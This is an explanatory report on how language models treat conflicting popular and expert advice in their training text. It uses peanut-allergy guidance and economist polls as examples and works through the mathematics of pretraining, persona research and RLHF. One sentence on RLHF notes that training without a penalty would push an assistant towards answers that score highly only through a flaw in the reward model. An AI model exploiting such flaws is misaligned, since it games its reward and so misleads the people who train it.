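# Conventional Advice and Expert Standards in Language Models

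## Popular opinion, expert standards and truth

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. People ask them for advice on health, money, work and family. The collection contains conflicting answers to many of these questions because it mixes parents' forums and newspaper columns with clinical guidelines, some of them decades old. What a model recommends depends on how its training treats these conflicts.

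Many American parents wait longer than allergy specialists recommend before giving their babies peanut. Specialists now recommend starting at around six months, though not before four, because early feeding helps to prevent peanut allergy. Samady, Jibrell and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Understanding and Implementation of Early Peanut Introduction*, cite a 2021 national survey in which fewer than one in five parents had given peanut before seven months, and fewer than three in five by the first birthday.

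Their main evidence is the LEAP trial, published in 2015, which randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* (Kusari, Han and Eichenfield, 2018) reports that among infants whose skin showed no reaction to peanut at the start, 1.9% of those assigned to eat it developed the allergy, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to avoid it. Among infants with a mild skin reaction, the figures were 10.3% and 35.3%.

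We can judge a piece of advice against what most people say, what experts recommend, or what is true. *Conventional advice* here means the recommendation that appears most often in general public text on a question. The *expert standard* is what qualified people or bodies in a field recommend, as recorded in a guideline, panel vote, systematic review or formal model. For the peanut advice, the truth is what happens to babies who eat peanut early or late. We can't look this up directly, so a good trial is about the closest we can get.

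Even popular opinion is hard to use as a yardstick. *Food allergen introduction practices and parent/caregiver attitudes based on family history* (Smith, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2021 survey of 3,062 American parents and carers. Among respondents from families where neither parent had a food allergy, 13% had heard of the 2017 recommendation on introducing peanut early. Asked whether peanut in the first year lowers the risk of allergy, 14% said "very much so", 19% said "not at all", and the largest group, 34%, did not know. Parents who do not know probably write little on the subject, so a poll is only a proxy for what the training text contains.

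### How far economists and the public differ

Economics has unusually good data on the gap between public and expert opinion, because the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly polls a panel of about 40 senior economists on policy questions. For *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Sapienza and Zingales simplified the wording of 19 of the panel's questions and put them to representative samples of roughly 1,000 American households between December 2011 and December 2012. The share agreeing with a statement differed between economists and households by 35 percentage points on average. Politics explains little of this difference. When Sapienza and Zingales restricted the household sample to Democrats with some trust in markets, who resemble the panel in outlook, the gap was still 30 points.

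| Statement, shortened | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or without opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 22.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 75.7% | 11.4% | 31.4% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off on average | 46.2% | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
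| The 2009 stimulus was worth its cost | 43.4% | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 56.3% | 51.4% | 42.9% |

The gap tends to be widest where economists agree most. It was about four points narrower for every ten points more uncertainty on the panel, though this relation is significant only at the 10% level and "Buy American" does not fit it well. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a public that splits near the middle will be about 50 points from a unanimous panel and close to a divided one, whatever the reasons for their opinions.

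Not knowing what economists think does not seem to fully explain why people disagree with them. Sapienza and Zingales tested this by having interviewers first say that nearly all experts agreed. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26% and support for NAFTA from 46% to 51%, but belief that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

This comparison is weakened by differences in how the questions to the two groups were worded. In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) avoided this problem by giving identical questions to 2,056 members of the public and to 36 economists from the same panel. They scored answers from −1 (complete disagreement with the expert view) to +1 (complete agreement), with "don't know" as zero. On whether a single company is a riskier investment than a stock fund, economists averaged 0.98 and the public 0.25. The averages were 0.62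 and −0.04 on the benefits of free trade, and 0.66 and 0.08 on whether supply and demand, rather than speculators, drive oil prices.

Most of these public scores are near zero, well above −1. About a quarter of answers were "don't know", and Nordhaus and Rivers describe the public as more uninformed than wrong on the eight questions in their main index. There were exceptions outside the index. For example, economists mostly rejected the claim that robots and artificial intelligence would raise unemployment substantially within about twenty years, while the public leaned towards accepting it.

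The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to general readers, later published a much smaller comparison of the panel's views on ten newer statements with those of 100 people recruited online. Among those who gave an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists favoured a law against "price gouging", meaning excessive prices during a market shock. But 95% of the public and 100% of the economists agreed that securing semiconductor supplies should be a strategic aim, so the public does not always disagree with a firm expert consensus. The average gap was 25 points, which is not strictly comparable with the earlier 35 because the newer figure leaves out everyone who was uncertain, while the older one counts them as not agreeing.

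### When the expert standard is wrong and ordinary practice is right

An answer that meets the expert standard can still be wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children with a food-allergic parent or sibling should avoid peanut until age three. According to Kusari and colleagues, this advice rested on expert consensus and not on clinical evidence. It also differed from European guidelines of the previous year, which advised avoidance only until five months. An adviser who repeated the American advice to such a family in 2005 would have met the American expert standard but, judging by the later trial, given harmful advice.

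Meanwhile, Israeli parents commonly fed their babies a peanut snack called Bamba. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that the prevalence of peanut allergy was 0.17% in Israel and 1.85% in the United Kingdom, where parents traditionally did not give babies peanut in their first year. A comparison between countries cannot establish the cause, but it was a reason for running the LEAP trial, which supported the Israeli practice.

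The correction was slow. Experts began withdrawing the advice to delay around 2008, according to *Real-World LEAP Implementation*, but guidelines did not recommend starting early until about 2016. In 2010, an American panel found insufficient evidence for delay but offered no prevention strategy in its place, according to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*. Some evidence from outside the trial supports the newer standard. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported in October 2025 that the share of children with a peanut allergy diagnosis in a multi-state network of clinics had fallen from 0.79% before the new guidelines to 0.45% after them. Other changes over the same years could have contributed to the fall.

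*Superseded guidance*, a recommendation that experts have since changed or withdrawn, can also persist as conventional advice. After 2008, most parents in a large Australian study still avoided giving their babies peanut throughout the first year of life. Samady and colleagues interviewed one mother who was "a little bit shocked" by the change because she had followed the old rule with a child twelve years older.

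Back pain seems to be a similar case. Doctors once routinely recommended rest and ordered scans. Under current guidelines, they should order scans only when they suspect serious disease, and should advise most patients to stay active. In a 2018 survey of adults in Newfoundland, Canada, 54% of respondents still thought x-rays or scans were necessary for the best care (Hall, Coombs and colleagues, 2021, *What do the general public believe about the causes*). Only 14% of the households replied, and nine in ten respondents had had back pain, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

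In the same survey, though, 55% agreed with the expert advice that a person with back pain should try to stay active, and only 11% disagreed. *Beliefs about back pain and pain management behaviours, and their associations* reports that 40% of Scottish adults endorsed staying active in 2000, as did 80% of New Zealanders in 2012. Conventional advice is often right, probably in part because the public absorbs expert advice over time. It also varies by place and year, so claims about what most people say should specify a country and a date, just as guidelines should.

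Experts can also disagree, or answer a narrower question than the one people have in mind. Nordhaus and Rivers found that the panel's view on artificial intelligence and jobs had reversed. In 2019, 42% of the economists expected a substantial rise in long-term unemployment and 24% did not; in 2022 the shares were 16% and 75%. The later question had simpler wording, which may account for some of the swing. Wording clearly affected answers to another question. Economists shown the statement that income differences mainly reflect skill and effort were about evenly split, with an average of −0.11. Those shown its exact negation rejected it on average, which implies +0.44 for the original. The groups had only 18 and 16 people, but the difference is statistically significant.

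Sapienza and Zingales caution against using the panel's answers as a policy tool. They argue that economists take a question literally and grant the usual assumptions, while the public does neither. For example, a carbon tax is clearly better for drivers only if the government returns the revenue. When told to suppose that the government promised to do this, only 17% of the people who preferred car standards changed their minds, and about half of the rest said they did not trust the government to keep the promise. If Sapienza and Zingales are right, both groups may be correct about the question they think they are answering. This matters for testing language models because researchers have also used the panel's answers as an answer key for them.

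### How a model learns, and two expectations about its advice

Developers build a language model in two main phases. In *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats an enormous number of times. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent case in full. The largest of its six models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this phase.

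This procedure does not distinguish good advice from bad. A model gains as much from correctly predicting a mistaken forum post as from correctly predicting a guideline. But developers partly choose the mixture of text. They filter what they collect, and the K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text with software. The balance of opinion in training text may therefore differ from the balance among the public.

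*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually train the model further on example answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct results on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Software can check a sum, but it can check advice on feeding a baby only after someone has decided which answer counts as correct, which again requires choosing a yardstick. Finally, a product may use *retrieval*, which fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers.

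The first of two rival expectations is that a text predictor repeats the majority view. In the simplest version, *frequency matching*, the model gives each answer a probability equal to how often it appears in the training text. If seven passages in ten tell parents to delay introducing peanut, "delay" gets 70%, and a product that always picks the most likely answer will recommend delay every time. Such a model would produce *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers it gives because they are common in its training text. Researchers built the TruthfulQA test to detect them.

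The second expectation is that the model learns to tell better sources from worse ones. Different words follow "in our randomised trial" and "my mother-in-law swears by", so a model that predicts both well has to distinguish the two kinds of text. Post-training could then steer the assistant towards the more reliable kind, even where less reliable text is more common.

A small experiment suggests that whether a model favours correct answers over equally common wrong ones may depend on the type of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability it assigns to the correct and possible wrong solutions combined. When the errors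 were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model also showed no preference for the correct solution, giving it 48.8%.

Many people repeat the same popular misconception, so it resembles the consistent rule more than a random error. But these were tiny models doing arithmetic, and the largest K2-Horizon model has over four thousand times as many parameters. Consistency also cannot be the whole explanation, because one false rule of a different design lost ground to the correct answer.

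To separate the two expectations in a real assistant, a tester needs *discriminating questions*, on which the public's usual answer differs from the expert answer. A question about price gouging would work, unlike one about semiconductor supply. The tester also needs to know when experts gave each piece of advice, because it can change. A model that tells parents not to give a child peanut before age three could be repeating what other parents say, or what American paediatricians said in 2000.

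## What training on text does with conflicting advice

Whether a model repeats the majority view or separates better sources from worse ones depends first on what pretraining optimises. Developers train models to minimise cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

$$L(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $x$ is a piece of text drawn from it, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $x$. The term in brackets is a penalty that is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training makes the average penalty, called the loss, as small as it can.

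Now take a question with only two answers in the training text. A share $q$ of the documents gives answer B, and the model gives B a probability $r$. The average loss on this question is

$$-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $r$ is $-q/r+(1-q)/(1-r)$, which is zero only at $r=q$, so frequency matching gives the lowest loss. If 20% of the documents advise B, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.50 for a model that gives B a probability of 20%, 0.69 for one that gives it 50%, and 0.93 for one that gives it 1%. Putting 99% on the majority answer therefore produces a higher loss than splitting the probability evenly.

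The result holds for any number of answers and sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that perfectly fits text from several sources will reproduce the average of the sources' probabilities. The paper's set-up has every source contribute equally. If some sources write more on a question than others, the average weights each source by how much it writes on that question.

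Real models only approximate this optimum, since an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that training should at least remove systematic over- or underconfidence. If a model gave its favoured answers more total probability than they have in the text, shrinking those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. They point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. This supports frequency matching on advice only indirectly, because it compares the model's probabilities with an answer key and not with the proportions of conflicting documents in the training text.

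### A worked example

Suppose that 100 documents in the training text answer the same question. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of document | Advise A | Advise B | Share advising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Professional | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 20% |

A model predicts each token from the text before it, so frequency matching applies separately to each context. With the same parameters, the ideal model gives B a probability of 0.20 after a prompt that gives no clue about the kind of document, and 0.80 after a prompt that could only open a professional document.

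Training pushes the model to learn this distinction. Without it, the lowest possible average loss on the question is 0.50, while a model that always recognises the kind of document can reach 0.26. This reduction is the mathematical basis for the second expectation, that a text predictor learns to tell sources apart. Both this expectation and frequency matching follow from the same training objective, and they conflict only when the context gives little information about the source.

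Most prompts are somewhere in between. If the model gives probability $w$ to the professional kind, its probability for B is $0.05+0.75w$, and B overtakes A once $w$ passes 0.6. A single technical term can be enough to put B ahead. Suppose the term appears in half of the professional documents and one in twenty of the popular ones, regardless of which answer they give. A prompt containing it raises $w$ from 0.20 to 0.71 and the probability of B to 0.59. A hurried question in everyday language lowers $w$, so before any post-training, a parent who writes like other parents should tend to get the answer that other parents give.

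There is some evidence from real pretraining that information about a document's origin helps a model learn. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested this by placing labels, such as the document's web address or a quality score, before the text. It reports that a model trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Coarse labels did not noticeably change training speed.

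Developers can also change the mix of training documents. In the example, they would have to discard 67 of the 80 popular documents to make B the more likely answer to a neutral prompt, assuming the remaining 13 were as one-sided as the rest. The same arithmetic applies wherever older studies outnumber newer ones.

A product must turn the model's probabilities into one answer. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, 20 users in 100 who ask the neutral question will get B. Products often sharpen the probabilities first. One reason, according to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), is that sharpening limits the damage from small errors that accumulate over a long text. The usual control is *temperature*. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, A's 80%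 becomes 94%. At zero, the product always picks the most likely answer, so an 80% majority in the documents becomes 100% of the advice. After the professional prompt, B's 80% also becomes 100%.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

A model that always picks the most likely answer is in effect taking a vote among its sources, and the result can be better than any single source. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess by training 50-million-parameter models on online games, leaving out players rated above a chosen level. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. This advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, as the theory predicts, because the average of several players cannot be better than the best of them.

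The vote works because weak players make different mistakes, so each bad move gets few votes, while the good move gets one from everyone who saw it. A third model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outplay those players. Zhang and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less in common positions, and they think this is the reason.

The effect can be very large for facts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated sources write sentences about it. Each source got 20% of the facts right, and its errors were independent of the other sources' errors. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on text from 100 of these sources. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it was roughly as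 inaccurate as its sources.

Suppose 100 people vote on a question. Of these, 20 know the answer and the other 80 guess among 40 wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets about two votes, so the right one wins with 20. But if 30 of the 80 share the same misconception, that answer wins by 30 to 20. Voting therefore filters out errors that people make separately, but not those they have in common.

Advice is a hard case for this mechanism because many practical questions have only two or three possible answers, so wrong answers can't vary much. For example, a parent can introduce peanut to a baby early or late, so everyone who gets it wrong makes the same mistake. Popular advice also spreads from person to person, which makes the errors even more alike.

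Abreu and colleagues recognise that non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way for a model to outperform its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, the text on each topic will come mainly from those who understand it, and the model can be accurate on every topic even though each source knows only a few. In their experiments this worked when sources knew as little as 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough sources and they rarely wrote about topics outside their expertise. How well it works for advice probably varies a lot by field. It seems plausible that most people who write about contract law understand it, but this is less plausible for feeding babies, saving money or managing a team, because people write about these whether or not they have any training.

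### Training on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

A vote depends on how often each answer appears. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems made the frequencies equal by pairing each correct solution with one wrong solution. The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step working. In one condition, the wrong solution contained a random slip, such as $6x+15-4x=2x+11$. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$.

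To score a model, Krestnikov computed $c/(c+w)$, where $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $w$ is the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50% however many wrong solutions are possible, because only one of them appears in that text. The last column of the table gives results for the more common pairwise test, which measures how often the model assigns the correct solution a higher probability per token than one wrong solution.

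| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Pairwise wins, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

Small models assign some probability to solutions they never saw, so their low scores against random errors don't show that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in it, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored 64%, where a perfect model would score 100%. On another set, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, models already preferred correct solutions at 12 million parameters (57.6%), and the score reached 59.4% at 86 million.

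Models of every size showed no preference for truth over one consistent false rule. Their scores, 43.5 to 48.8%, were slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and models assign more probability to shorter strings. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were 46.7 to 49.3%.

The pairwise test greatly overstates a model's preference for correct answers because it ignores how wrong answers divide their probability. If a model gives the correct answer 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible mistakes, it favours neither truth nor error overall, but the correct answer still wins every comparison by 50% to 5%. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability is 9 points above its neutral value, while the pairwise score is 37 points above its own, about four times as much.

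An earlier version of Krestnikov's own work had this problem. It concluded that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, mainly because pairwise wins rose from 47% to 79% when the errors came from two false rules instead of one. On the corrected measure, the share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. Pairwise results from other studies of contradictory training data need the same check whenever the false side can take more than one form.

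When most solutions followed the same false rule, the model preferred the false version more often than the rule's share of the solutions. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false version. Random errors were less damaging. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would score 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model scored 36.1%.

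Both halves of the main result also held in larger models, up to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against one false rule. In another condition, where a digit visible in the problem determined which of about ten mistakes appeared, the share of the correct answer fell to between 43.1 and 44.7%. Krestnikov cannot tell whether these models leaned towards the errors or were just less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct answer still beat the particular mistake in the training text. Even so, errors harm a model's accuracy less when nothing in the question predicts them, and popular misconceptions are usually quite predictable from the question.

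Krestnikov has no explanation for one result that does not fit. Models of every size preferred the correct answer to a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in the working (55.6% at 86 million parameters).

It is uncertain how far these results apply to advice. The models are small, and mathematics differs from infant feeding in that a learner can check one step against another. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by swapping names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text again showed no preference for the true version. But the mathematics problems lack the signals of a reliable source that real text usually has, so a model cannot use the distinction between popular and professional documents.

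### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a way a model could use such signals. Larger models had tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, although a follow-up study found that the trend reversed at still larger sizes. Other researchers could tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true. Joshi and colleagues wanted to explain how a model trained without labels for truth could carry this information.

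No source on the internet is right about everything, but sources that are often right tend to resemble one another, for instance in their formal style or the facts they agree on. The hypothesis is that the model learns during pretraining to group such sources into a *persona*, a cluster with common features, and infers from the prompt which persona is likely to be writing. In the worked example, "professional" would then be a category that the model had learned across thousands of topics and could apply to a question on which it had seen little professional text.

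In this work, "truthful" means consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, which this report calls the expert standard. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model can recognise text that sounds like expert consensus, including consensus that later turns out to be wrong. Such a model trained on the paediatric advice of 2000 would have had no basis for classing that advice as false.

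Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, to predict whether its answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful before it had produced any of the answer. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its predictions that are correct, peaked at about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. Some of the information it used was evidently in the question, perhaps in its style or in a false assumption behind it.

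For the second observation, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Human ratings were lower but also rose, from 32% to 58%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the automated score to 10%. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help answer the test questions, they concluded that Alpaca had switched persona. Training on ordinary trivia and search questions had no such benefit.

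Part of the gain may come from the model learning to disagree, since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the correct answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. These results are stronger evidence that a model can pick up a general tendency to be wrong than that it can pick up a general tendency to be right.

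The arithmetic experiment tested where a persona comes from. Joshi and colleagues invented operators, each with one true and one false meaning, and trained small models from scratch on equations labelled with the name of the simulated writer. In one version, some writers almost always used the true meanings and others used the false ones. The models were then given equations from new writers on three operators and had to predict how those writers would use a fourth. They correctly predicted that a writer who was consistently truthful on the first three would also be truthful on the fourth.

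In the other version, each of the established writers was right about a different pair of operators, with little overlap. The model had seen the true meaning of every operator, but no group of writers was reliable on all of them. It now predicted that the most truthful newcomer would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the established writer most like this newcomer was wrong about it. If the experiment is a fair guide, a model needs sources that are reliable across topics, not just correct statements scattered through its text. The set-up made the task easier in one respect, since real documents seldom name a writer whose record the model has already learned.

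### Later tests of the hypothesis

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn a signal for truth without relying on style. They start from the idea that false statements may occur together. In 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports the idea only loosely, because the label marks events that an article describes as not having happened, and a writer can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

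They then trained a very small model on pairs of simple facts that were either both correct or both random. It first memorised the correct facts. Much later in training, when the first fact of a pair was wrong, it began to lower its confidence in the memorised answer to the second. Detecting whether a text is reliable helps a model predict it, even when true and false texts look alike.

Llama 3 8B, a full-scale model from 2024, behaved similarly. When asked what language someone speaks, it assigned the right answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Misconceptions in a prompt may therefore make further misconceptions more likely, even if the model could have answered correctly without them.

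However, "truth" in the small model is the attribute that appears most often with a given subject in training. Ravfogel and colleagues note that work on larger models usually finds this same simple kind of truth, agreement with the majority of examples. This makes no difference for a question like the capital of France. On a discriminating question, where most documents repeat the public's answer, it would mark the popular answer as true and the expert one as false. Finding a representation of truth inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell expert advice from a popular error.

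*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a more formal version of the persona idea, the Persona Selection Model, in which a model continually identifies the persona that fits its context. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that post-training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many writers, whose values the assistant would then inherit. Models also may not have one general "truthful" category. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites recent work in which some internal signals for truth apply across subjects and others only within one. If so, a model might separate good sources from bad ones on vaccines but not on pensions.

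Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested conflicts in the prompt by giving 13 open-weight models contradictory information attributed to invented sources. The models preferred information from governments or newspapers to information from individuals or social media, so they had learned something about which sources deserve trust, as the second expectation predicts. But repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. Because the models read the conflicting information while answering, the experiment does not show what happens when the same conflict appears in pretraining data.

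### What sounds true and what is true

Even a model that has learned the difference between plausible and true statements may not use it consistently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes during training, using the checkpoints (copies saved during training) that the developers of OLMo 3 released for its 7 and 32 billion parameter models.

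The prompts began with a series of obvious claims labelled true or false. The claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, for example, sounds false and is false. The labels therefore fit two rules equally well, "answer what is true" and "answer what sounds true". The model then had to judge a claim for which the two rules give different answers. Some of these claims were surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and others were common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The misconceptions are a factual counterpart of the discriminating questions needed to test advice.

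The checkpoints switched back and forth between the two rules, sometimes abruptly, rather than relying on plausibility early in training and gradually giving it up. Apertus, another pair of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Wen and colleagues' clearest figures come from a different test, in which the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must work out the next sum rather than continue the count. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on it after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

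Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, so general instability is not the cause of the swings. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and deeper ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training helps determine which one the model uses. Larger models used the deeper way more often.

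If advice behaves like these claims, whether a model repeats a misconception could depend partly on when its developers stopped pretraining. This is very uncertain, because the prompts deliberately included a tempting shortcut and the checkpoints had not yet been through the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. But some differences between checkpoints do survive further training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that had done well across their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same extra training in mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the second scored 29.8%.

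### Is a model the "average of the internet"?

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that critics who dismiss language models as the average of the internet confuse the distribution a model has learned with the particular answers people see. The distribution includes rare patterns as well as common ones, and a different prompt or temperature can bring out the rare ones. Lin attributes bland, consensus-like output mostly to product choices, such as low temperatures, uniform instructions to the assistant, and post-training that favours generic phrasing (where typicality bias among human raters may play a part).

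The worked example supports Lin on the main point. The model never blends A and B into a compromise, and with the right prompt it gives the professional answer with 80% probability. The slogan is correct in the narrow sense that the ideal model averages probabilities over its sources, which is different from averaging their answers.

People use the product with its default settings, and many ask for advice in ordinary language. If the default is to give the most likely answer, and nothing in the prompt or in post-training points towards professional text, they will get the majority view every time. The default is a product choice that developers could change, but that does not make the advice less conventional.

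Lin also lists systems that far exceeded typical human output, including AlphaGo, which found strong Go moves that professionals had hardly ever played. Many of these systems depend on a program that can score each attempt, and Lin accepts that the approach is weaker where the criteria are ambiguous or contested. This is often true of advice. Lin's other main examples rely on retrieval. PaperQA2, which searches for and reads whole scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on questions about the research literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts. This result is encouraging for fields with a good literature to search, but it is little evidence of what a model would recommend from its training alone.

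Lin suggests varying the prompt and the temperature and reporting the settings. In the worked example, a tester who asked one neutral question at a temperature of zero would record A and conclude that the model follows the public. Repeating the question at a temperature of 1 would show that B still had a 20% chance, and asking it in a clinician's words would produce B most of the time.

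## How training on human ratings changes the advice

In the worked example, the ideal text predictor gives answer A to a neutral question 80% of the time. Most people use such a predictor only after post-training has made it an assistant, and each step of post-training can change the split between A and B. Two of these steps are *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which it learns from people's choices between answers.

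### From ratings to a reward

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of RLHF in three stages. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

The usual formula for the second stage is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

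$$P(y \text{ beats } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. If three raters in four choose B over A, B's score ends up about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than A's.

The third stage maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the highest-scoring answer, even if it scored highly only because of a flaw in the reward model. The ideal result is

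$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's probability for an answer before this training, $\pi^*$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the rated pairs, but they aim at the same result.

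If three in four raters prefer B in the worked example, training multiplies the odds of B by 3 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 9 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The probability of B rises from 20% to 43% in the first case and to 69% in the second. If three in four prefer A instead, it falls to 8% and 3%, respectively. Ratings can therefore overturn the majority view in the training text or strengthen it, depending on what the raters believe and what they can judge.

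### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also tend to prefer familiar-sounding text among equally good answers. They call this *typicality bias* and trace it to findings in psychology, for example that people tend to think text is more truthful when it is easy to process. Their model of the reward adds a term for familiarity:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

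The first term is how good the answer really is, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term uses the pretrained model's own probability as a measure of how typical the answer is, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters give to this. Putting this reward into the previous formula gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

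If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and training sharpens the model's original distribution over answers. If two equally good answers have probabilities of 70% and 30% and $\gamma$ is 2, squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but training changes the model itself. The less common answer can still become the more likely one if it is better, but its quality must multiply its odds by more than 5.4, compared with 2.3 if raters had no typicality bias.

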